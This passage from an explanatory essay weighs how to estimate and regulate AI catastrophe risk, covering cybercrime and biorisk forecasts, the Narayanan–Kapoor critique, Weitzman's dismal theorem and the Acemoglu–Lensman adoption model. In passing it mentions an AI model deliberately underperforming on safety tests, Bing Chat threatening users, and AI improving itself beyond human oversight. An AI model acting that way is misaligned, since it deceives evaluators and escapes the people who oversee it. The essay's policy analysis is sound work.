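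The models leave out any improvement in defences, so they would overestimate the harm, but they also don't treat rare disasters separately, which probably makes the estimate too low. Attacks that nobody carries out today are hard to estimate because their starting value is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. Much of the data on existing attacks is also poor, since criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

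The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a term for the chance that an attacker gets such access. An analyst could then estimate the effect of a policy as well as the hazard. A safeguard that halved this chance would halve the harm that AI adds, provided the attackers it stopped didn't switch to a less protected AI.

No one has yet checked such a model's totals against what happened, a test Armstrong and Green would require before anyone used the model. Murray and colleagues instead propose checking the estimates as they go, for example by recording predictions before a trial's results are known. One of their models already implies that each criminal group will carry out many more extortion attacks once AI can complete BountyBench, an increase large enough for security firms to notice. Even a clear result would be hard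 to interpret, because AI models and criminals' habits both change while the data are being collected.

### Expert forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Biological attacks are so rare that there is even less data to build a model from. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, researchers skipped most of the intermediate steps and asked 46 experts and 22 generalists directly for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had a doctorate.

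Participants first gave a probability with no conditions attached, then one for each of 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a certain ability by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems that arise in laboratory experiments. Participants also considered worlds in which AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, with and without safeguards. The last column of the table shows each probability multiplied by the minimum of 100,000 deaths.

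| Condition | Median expert's yearly risk | Expected deaths a year, at 100,000 per epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches the top team of virologists | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

The generalists gave similar answers. Under one of the two safeguards, AI companies would keep their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) private and prevent users from getting round the models' restrictions. Under the other, the law would require companies that make custom DNA and other genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

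In the four-part forecast, the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is a policy effect of 68%, if the answers describe what the safeguards would cause. At the minimum death toll, that would save 850 lives a year on average. The estimate covers both safeguards together, so it doesn't show what screening alone would achieve. It also depends on the baseline, since some companies would screen orders without a law. Screening in the United States was largely voluntary for decades before recent administrations began to press for it, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

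A median is also awkward to use in the formula, which requires an average. Suppose five experts put the risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. Their median is 0.3%, but their average is about 2.3%, nearly eight times as high, almost entirely because of the expert who answered 10%. The bars around each median in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary are confidence intervals for the median, so they show how precisely the survey estimated it and can be narrow even if individual answers differ by a factor of a hundred. Participants in the institute's later work evidently disagreed to some extent at first, because their forecasts converged on a notably narrower range after they saw one another's forecasts and the results of a laboratory trial of AI help for novices.

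Most participants in the study expected AI to reach the abilities in question between 2030 and 2040, and most thought it wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030. When the researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached another of the abilities, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

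Taken at face value, the experts' own answers then implied a risk of 1.5% rather than 0.3%. Because the forecast was split into parts, the researchers could replace the part that turned out to be wrong and keep the rest. With a single overall figure, they wouldn't have known how to revise it. But people who misjudged how soon AI would pass the test may also have misjudged what passing it means. An expert who had thought the test was very demanding might then decide that it was a poor guide to real danger, in which case 1.5% would be too high. A correct forecast of the timing would have made the link between the test and an epidemic more credible, but it wouldn't have tested that link.

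Luca Righetti, who co-wrote that study, made a more detailed estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), combining historical cases with expert judgement. In his scenario, AI increases the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and a study of the practical obstacles to an attack also gives worrying results. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. He put the harm at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion.

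Those figures imply that an average epidemic would kill roughly two million people, 20 times the minimum in the survey. Two analysts could agree about the hazard and still differ by a factor of 20 on the benefit of preventing it. Reviewers of Righetti's report gave similar median ranges, all with high uncertainty. However, the Forecasting Research Institute helped Righetti run a forecasting survey for the report, so the report's similarity to the institute's own study is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

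### When splitting a forecast makes it more accurate

Some of the main evidence for decomposition comes from Armstrong, who also thought climate policy should wait for valid forecasts. In an early experiment, described in *Judgmental Decomposition*, he and his colleagues asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid film used in the United States in 1970. Few people have a good sense of a number like that, but they can do better by estimating, say, how many households own the right kind of camera and how much film each uses, then multiplying.

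MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that decomposition improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were extreme and very uncertain. On six ordinary problems, it was no more accurate than a direct guess. They then ran experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems, and decomposition again helped when the answer was extreme and uncertain. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), a later review of forecasting methods, reports that decomposition reduced errors by 35%.

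These results may not apply to the probability of an AI catastrophe, although that probability is clearly uncertain. In the film problem, participants estimated a quantity whose parts they knew something about from everyday life. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor's review, recommends splitting an estimate only when people can judge the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. A cybercrime expert may well know more about how often criminals get into a network than about the total damage they do each year, but it is less clear that anyone knows more about each step towards an unprecedented catastrophe than about the catastrophe itself.

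*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* makes a related criticism of forecasts that multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, and cites several writers who argue that such forecasts are consistently too low. Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If an event requires seven steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the event has a 21% chance. A forecaster who cautiously puts each step at 70% gets 8%. The product also covers only the route the forecaster thought of, and a catastrophe that could happen in several ways is more likely than any one of them.

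Murray and colleagues' models share the second weakness. Analysts who use this type of model normally add a "leak" term to allow for routes they have left out. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledged that they couldn't have included every route. MacGregor's advice to split the same problem in several ways and combine the results would partly fix this, because a route missing from one version may appear in another.

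### Parts that vary together

MacGregor also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors that go in the same direction. If a risk model has ten parts with independent errors, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel out. But if every part is 10% too low, the product is 65% too low. A failure of AI testing could cause such errors. If the testers didn't draw out an AI model's full abilities, or if it deliberately performed badly, every estimate based on its test results would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if they included the probability of such a failure in their risk models, it would outweigh any other single part.

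The quantities themselves can also vary together, and then multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer even if each average is right. Suppose there are either 100 attackers who each have a 1% chance of success or 300 who each have a 3% chance, and the two cases are equally likely. Multiplying the averages, 200 attackers and 2%, gives four successful attacks. But the expected number is five, because the first case gives one success on average and the second gives nine. A link between the number of attackers and their chance of success is plausible, because easier attacks attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues' models don't include this link. They use the chance of each stage given success at the one before, which only accounts for dependence between the stages of an attack.

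The dependence between the hazard and the policy effect may be the most important one for a regulator. The example rule's expected benefit fell from $180 million to $84 million, below its cost, when the policy effect was 10% in the high-hazard world and 35% in the low-hazard one. The table breaks down the $84 million.

| | Chance | Expected yearly loss without the rule | Policy effect | Expected benefit at 60% implementation |
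|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-hazard world | 20% | $4.2 billion | 10% | $252 million |
| Low-hazard world | 80% | $200 million | 35% | $42 million |
| Average | | $1 billion | 30% | $84 million |

The benefit shrinks because the high-hazard world accounts for 84% of the expected loss, although it has only a 20% chance of being the real one. Policy effects should be weighted by the loss they act on, which makes the average effect 14% rather than 30%.

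The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is negative and lowers the expected benefit by $96 million. It could as easily be positive. If the rule cut the loss by 50% in the dangerous world and 25% in the safer one, perhaps because large, obvious dangers are easier to guard against, the average cut would still be 30% but the expected benefit would be $276 million. So an analyst who knew all the averages exactly still couldn't tell whether to recommend the rule.

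Analysts can deal with this by asking experts to estimate the policy's effect separately in each world instead of giving one overall figure. The 2025 biorisk study did this in part, since its participants judged the safeguards in worlds where AI had already enabled many non-experts to make influenza virus. The 68% reduction therefore applies to a high-hazard world, where most of the expected loss would be. Using the same figure for a world where AI gave novices little help would mean assuming that the safeguards worked equally well there, and they would have much less AI-related risk to remove.

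## The view that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the estimates for the worst AI hazard are too poor for governments to use. People who build risk models, by contrast, think a rough estimate is better than an unstated one. Narayanan and Kapoor argued their view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In August 2026 they still listed it among their foundational essays in *The newsletter at a glance*.

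Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction as a basis for policy, but they support several policies that don't depend on such estimates. They don't object to forecasting extinction as research or to companies using the forecasts, and they accept that a unique event can in principle have a probability. They are also less strict than Green and Armstrong, who wanted a valid forecast of every part before a government acted.

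### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past events, by working from a trusted theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Insurers predict a driver's chance of a crash from the past records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. An insurer could group drivers by city, age or type of car, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to show whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it.

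Even plentiful data may not help if the event is much more extreme than anything on record. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, illustrates this with a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose frequency fell in a regular pattern as the death toll rose. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a chance of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the recorded death tolls span only a thousandfold range, and the extension goes ten millionfold beyond it. If the decline steepened very slightly as death tolls rose, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

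Defenders of forecasting reply that people often have to judge events without a close precedent, and that numbers help them do it. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the crowd put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for using numbers in geopolitics, but history contains many invasions, and the outcome of this forecast was known within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that reference classes can work for such events, but they think they work much less well for extinction from AI.

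A good theory can make up for a lack of precedents. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a very large one will occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. AI forecasters have no theory of this quality. Some assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, which is itself uncertain. Even if they were right, they would not know whether people could control such an AI.

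Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters. The wording of a question can matter even more. titotal cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates, whose median answer was a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers later gave people from the same sample examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million.

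With a world population of about 8 billion, the first answer implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. The respondents were not trained forecasters, and the lightning example may have pulled their second answers down, but asking for a percentage may have pulled their first answers up, because people rarely use percentages below 1% in daily life. A government that relied on this survey could justify almost any policy by choosing how to word the question.

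### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A sceptic might still trust a forecaster with a good record. Superforecasters earned their reputation by accurately forecasting questions that had answers within a few months or years. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

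Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, so the second forecaster scores better by about 0.0001. On an ordinary question, saying 70% instead of 60% about an event that does happen improves the score from 0.16 to 0.09, a gain about 700 times as large. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record on elections and interest rates while making every very small probability ten times too high.

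A fairer test would use only rare, unrelated events. Suppose one forecaster gives each event a 1% chance and the other gives it 0.1%. If 1% is right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of 300 such events will happen, so seeing none would be fairly strong evidence against the forecaster who said 1%. But if 0.1% is right, there is still a 26% chance that at least one will happen and the test won't produce that evidence. An evaluator would need about 630 events to keep the chance of picking the wrong forecaster below 5% in both cases, which would take about 630 years for a hazard with one forecast a year.

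Narayanan and Kapoor use a different thought experiment and arrive at far larger numbers. One forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the two forecasters answer different questions. An evaluator would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, the evaluator would need about a hundred million. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating very small risks.

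That conclusion is too strong, because the numbers depend on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical on the 99% of questions where the true probability was above 1%, and most of the effect of luck would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would involve probabilities below 1%, and an evaluator could leave out the rest. This is a lot of forecasts, but people could collect them in a field with many rare events, such as insurance.

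An evaluator could not test forecasters' skill on AI catastrophes, so they would have to use other kinds of rare events and assume that skill at predicting, say, plane crashes carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to trusting someone's prediction that aliens will land within a year because that person has a good record of predicting elections.

Some researchers avoid the long wait for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. This method, known as reciprocal scoring, worked as well as ordinary scoring in some trials, including one on the effects of Covid-19 policies. It depends on forecasters having evidence that leads them independently towards the truth. If they have little evidence, the easiest way to predict the others is to copy the last published median, and growing agreement would then reflect copying rather than accuracy.

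Narayanan and Kapoor trust forecasts of AI milestones more, such as forecasts of test results or economic effects, because enough of them can be checked to judge a forecaster's accuracy. But not every milestone matters for policy. On Metaculus, over 1,300 forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it had little relevance to policy, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

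Defenders of forecasting argue that people who keep getting AI milestones right probably understand the technology better, so their views on catastrophe deserve more weight. A good record on milestones seems a reasonable basis for trusting someone's forecast of when an ability will arrive. It is less helpful for judging what happens afterwards, since two forecasters could agree on every milestone and still differ by a factor of 100 on the chance that humans would lose control of the AI.

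### Whether an unreliable estimate means a low risk

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of their range.

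The point about scoring matters less than it seems to. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The forecaster gets the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is close to the top of the range. The formula for expected net benefit also requires the average, so reporting it would mislead only someone who took it for the forecaster's view of the most likely figure.

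Forecasts can also be either too high or too low. titotal describes an imaginary friend who knows little about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because anything lower would feel overconfident. Scientific estimates are nearer 1 in 14,000. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump only a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Silver probably did not account for the fact that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. The biosecurity forecasters also expected AI to take longer to match top virologists than it did.

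Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low. They argue that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates, and that nobody is using low estimates to justify restrictions. This is an argument about the burden of proof, like the one Armstrong and his colleagues made about climate. It gives no reason to think the risk is low. If a 1% estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, the true probability could be as low as 0.1% or as high as 10%.

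A reader raised a similar objection in a comment on the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and the reader asked how they could be confident of that if the risk was so hard to forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave a fuller answer in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that if only a few companies may build powerful AI, many products will rely on the same models and share their weaknesses, and only those companies' researchers will have the access needed to study the dangers. A restriction could then do harm, so the policy effect in the formula could be negative. In the example rule for AI developers, changing the policy effect from 30% to −10% would turn the expected benefit of $180 million a year into a loss of $60 million, before the $150 million cost. A higher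 hazard would make the loss larger. This is a stronger argument against restrictions than the unreliability of the hazard estimate, but it needs its own evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it is uncertain whether each policy, including inaction, would help or harm.

### Justifying a restriction to people who reject the estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main objection would apply even to an accurate estimate. They hold that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, burdens those companies and their users, so it owes them an explanation. A respected forecaster's estimate of 5% is not enough unless the forecaster can explain how they reached it.

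The objection applies to some policies more than others. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast a law that requires a licence to develop certain AI models with public funding for defences against AI risks. Both cost money, but only the licensing law restricts what people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't know how to quantify the harm of violating the principle, which is one reason they distrust cost-benefit analysis here. They also report that many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 did so because they thought the state was exceeding its authority for unconvincing reasons.

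However, if the principle ruled out every restriction based on a disputed estimate, it would rule out much ordinary regulation. FDA inferred most of its estimate of illness from produce, but it could defend the estimate because it had published the calculation, and critics could and did attack particular steps. That suggests a weaker requirement, that a government must be able to show its reasoning and answer objections, even if some people remain unconvinced. Present estimates of extinction risk would be hard to defend even under this requirement, because most forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave reasons closer to speculation than calculation.

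People exposed to the danger could object to inaction on the same grounds, since a government that does nothing may be relying on the belief that the risk is negligible, which reasonable people can also reject. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, the two cases differ because only one involves the state restricting someone. Whether a government also wrongs people by failing to protect them is a question of political philosophy that a better forecast wouldn't settle.

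The journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI was a normal technology, and concluded that it was dangerous enough to justify extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm that hasn't yet happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be, but they don't rule out precaution altogether.

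### The policies they prefer

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. In the 2025 essay, they recommend measures they expect to help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also want governments to reduce the uncertainty by funding research and monitoring how people use AI.

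They prefer to defend against misuse at the point where an attack would do harm. In a 2026 essay, they recommend AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and payments to experts who find software flaws. They also recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and closer tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. They accept tests of AI models before release as a mild form of intervention. They describe US export controls on chips as modest, but doubt that the controls keep dangerous abilities out of reach for more than a few months, because freely available models soon catch up.

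A government can adopt many of these measures without agreeing on the chance of extinction, but it still has to decide how much to spend. A hospital security programme that is worth $10 million against today's criminals might be worth $1 billion if AI were about to make attacks a hundred times as damaging. Some of the measures also carry risks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, yet they advise governments to promote such models cautiously for now. This makes sense only if the danger is small or distant enough for the benefits to outweigh it, and they don't say how small it would have to be.

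Narayanan and Kapoor came close to giving a number in 2024. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than what they would call techno-optimist, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%. They told the story to show that officials misread probabilities, but it also shows that people who avoid numbers still have some idea of which risks are large. If they write "negligible" instead of a number, one reader may take it to mean 1% and another 0.0001%.

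In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that treating AI as a normal technology was right "unless and until" there was some sharp break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September, commenting on Anthropic's data about how much of its research its AI does, he argued that a fully closed loop of this kind, without enough points for human oversight, would be a better target for regulation than computing power or thresholds for harm. At the time, the highest level of automation in the data stood at 0%.

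Regulators could watch for such a loop without estimating the chance of extinction, but they would need reliable information from inside the companies. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a related attempt at measurement in November by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic had made about two years' progress on benchmarks in one year, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic had commissioned the report and removed the most useful evidence from the published version. Readers therefore couldn't check the estimate, which is also Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about extinction forecasts.

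### Extinction and smaller hazards

Much of the argument applies only to extinction or other unprecedented disasters. Nobody could score a forecast of extinction if it happened. Some people also assign a near-infinite value to the loss from extinction, because it would prevent all future lives, so for them even a tiny probability would outweigh every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of eternal reward is enough reason to believe in God.

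Unlike an AI catastrophe, cybercrime happens every day, and insurers and police record some of it, so a forecast of next year's losses can be checked the year after. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell, an online review of legal research, reads Narayanan and Kapoor's broader argument as leaving room for laws on the harms that AI already causes. Narayanan and Kapoor treat cyberattacks as a real risk, and their case against restrictions in that area depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

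Some difficulties remain. No tested theory connects an AI model's benchmark results to the money that criminals steal, and the totals in Murray and colleagues' risk models depended heavily on who supplied the estimates. The legitimacy objection is weaker because the harm is visible, but a rule that limits what AI companies can release would still burden people who didn't commit the crimes. Forecasting a cyberattack that disables a national power grid for weeks would bring back the problem of rare events, since ordinary yearly losses provide little evidence about its probability.

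Like the probability of extinction, the probability of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths is hard to check. Within months, researchers can test some of the steps that could lead to one, such as whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. But even if the risk stayed constant, it would take about 200 years without such an epidemic to reject the biorisk experts' estimate of 1.5% a year at the 5% significance level.

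## The view that an uncertain hazard is a reason to regulate early

Governments will not wait the 200 years it would take to test an estimate of the risk of an AI-enabled epidemic, so officials will have to decide on weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think weak evidence counts against restrictions. Other researchers think it is a reason to regulate early, because the true hazard may be far worse than the best estimate and some harm is permanent. They also doubt that waiting will produce better evidence.

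### When the largest losses dominate the average

Very large losses are usually so unlikely that an analyst can leave them out when calculating the expected loss, but this depends on how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. The table compares two invented cases.

| Loss | Probability, falling a hundredfold at each step | Added to expected loss | Probability, falling tenfold at each step | Added to expected loss |
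|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | $10 million | 1% | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | $1 million | 0.1% | $10 million |
| $100 billion | 0.0001% | $100,000 | 0.01% | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.000001% | $10,000 | 0.001% | $10 million |

In the first case, the expected loss is about $11 million no matter how many rows the analyst adds. In the second, each new row adds another $10 million, so the total has no limit and depends on where the analyst stops. Statisticians call the extreme end of a distribution its tail, and the more slowly the probabilities fall, the fatter the tail.

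Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a result of this kind, which he called the dismal theorem. In his version, the harm to people's welfare has no limit, even though they can't lose more than they have. He assumed that each further loss does more harm as people get poorer, and that the harm grows without bound as consumption approaches zero.

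The fat tail comes from uncertainty about how much growth varies. Suppose that future growth in consumption follows a bell curve, on which extreme outcomes are very rare, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. Researchers estimate the width from limited observations, so there is always some chance that the curve is much wider than they think. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a fatter tail than any single bell curve has. More data makes the tail thinner, but with any finite amount of data, the harm from worse disasters still grows faster than their probability falls. There is therefore no limit to what people today should give up to secure a little more consumption in the future.

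An analyst can get a finite answer by setting a floor below which consumption can't fall. Weitzman did so, linking the floor to the value that people place on avoiding the end of civilisation. The answer still depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows. Weitzman considered values of 100 and 1,000 times consumption per person. At the higher value, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. At the lower value, the same formula gives 33%.

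Weitzman also argued that, other things being equal, the vaguer the probability of an extreme disaster, the more it should matter to anyone who dislikes risk. He disagreed with people who set aside tiny probabilities because they are speculative. He estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. He called these estimates unbelievably crude and thought their crudeness strengthened his argument.

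### The conditions the theorem needs

The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions, including that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus (2010) pointed out in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit the Earth. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive. If extinction is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is finite.

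The tail must also be very fat compared with people's dislike of risk. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the theorem holds only if

risk aversion > 1 + k

where k measures how quickly economic disasters become rarer as they get larger. He estimated k from the records of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for all falls in output of more than about 15% over ten years, and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Risk aversion would therefore have to exceed 5.2 or 3.4 on the usual scale, and Weitzman had used 2.

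This is reasonable evidence about national disasters, but other countries could still trade with the victims and send aid. The most extreme falls in the data all come from Liberia. The distribution of losses from worldwide catastrophes might have a fatter tail, and there is no record from which to estimate it.

The two economists disagreed less about ordinary cost-benefit analysis than the word "infinite" suggests. Nordhaus accepted that rare disasters can strongly affect the best policy even if the expected loss is finite. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (2018), the Australian economist John Quiggin argues that they do affect the best climate policy this strongly, because about half or more of the expected welfare loss comes from outcomes with a probability of 5% or less.

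The example rule for AI developers shows how a remote possibility can have this effect. The earlier calculation assumed that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it would cost $100 trillion instead. At a hazard of 1% a year, the expected annual loss doubles from $1 billion to about $2 billion. If the rule reduces the expected loss from both sizes of catastrophe by the same proportion, its expected benefit rises from $180 million to about $360 million a year, compared with a cost of $150 million. The rule now passes the test easily instead of narrowly, even though a catastrophe would still most likely cost $100 billion.

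### Harm that nobody can undo

Governments sometimes learn that a technology is harmful only after it has spread. Thomas Midgley invented a leaded petrol additive and the refrigerant Freon. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* recounts that the additive caused lead poisoning, Freon damaged the ozone layer, and both were eventually outlawed. A ban could stop new pollution but could not reverse the poisoning that had already happened.

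Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a mathematical model of how quickly a society should adopt a technology such as generative AI when it might turn out to be disastrous. They made these assumptions:

- The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one improves faster, however many industries use it.
- There is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a random time, after 20 years on average.
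- When it arrives, each industry that uses the new technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back.
- The damage is one to five times what the industry produces with the new technology, so it grows as the technology improves.
- People learn about the danger only as time passes without a disaster, and wider use does not speed up the learning.
- Society cares about the average outcome and has no extra dislike of risk.

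Under these assumptions, an industry should adopt the new technology when

extra output now > chance of a disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × losses from then on

If no disaster occurs, the chance that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Industries where a disaster would do less damage should therefore adopt the new technology first. Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, it should take about 40 years to reach every industry. If it improves by 3.8% a year, it should take almost 60.

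In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its abilities, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

Companies would move faster than this because they don't bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which could be profitable for the platforms and disastrous for democracy. A government could tax each industry's use of the technology according to the damage it would do to others, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. Either policy requires officials to have some idea of which uses would do the most damage.

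The waiting times depend heavily on the inputs. The model discounts future losses at 4% a year, so damage that grows at 3.8% a year hardly shrinks in value, and a permanent loss counts as 500 times its first-year amount. Raising the discount rate to 5% cuts the wait from almost 60 years to about 32. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use. Acemoglu and Lensman also warn that the model's inputs are hugely uncertain.

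If people learn about AI's dangers mainly by using it, trying it early in a few industries would be better than holding it back everywhere. The technology in the model improves whether or not anyone uses it, so the results support slower adoption more directly than slower development.

### Rules that are hard to repeal

Weitzman recognised that both waiting and acting early can be irreversible. Greenhouse gas emissions may turn out to be a hugely expensive mistake that nobody can undo, but so may large investments in clean technology that prove partly unnecessary. A regulation can also become permanent in practice, once companies have reorganised around it and some of them benefit because it keeps competitors out.

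The example rule had a 20% chance of a net benefit of $606 million a year and an 80% chance of a net loss of $114 million a year. Suppose everyone will find out in five years which figure is right. The table shows the total expected results over 20 years, without discounting.

| Policy | First 5 years | Next 15 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no possibility of repeal | $150 million | $450 million | $600 million |
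| Wait, then adopt only if the hazard is high | $0 | $1,818 million | $1,818 million |
| Adopt now, then repeal if the hazard is low | $150 million | $1,818 million | $1,968 million |

The government should adopt the rule now if it can repeal it later. Otherwise, it does three times as well by waiting, even though the rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost from the first day. Supporters of early regulation therefore have good reason to favour a rule that expires unless lawmakers renew it.

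Waiting works well in this example only because the evidence arrives whether or not the government acts. If no evidence arrives, the government gains nothing by waiting.

### Evidence that a rule can produce

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that much of the evidence won't arrive unless governments require it. Companies control most of the information about their AI systems and have reasons to keep it private. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put known dangers in writing because an opponent could use the documents in court, so investigating a danger may leave a company worse off.

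The available evidence can also be reassuring until shortly before a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. This is a reason to ask who benefits from a demand for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the demand is wrong.

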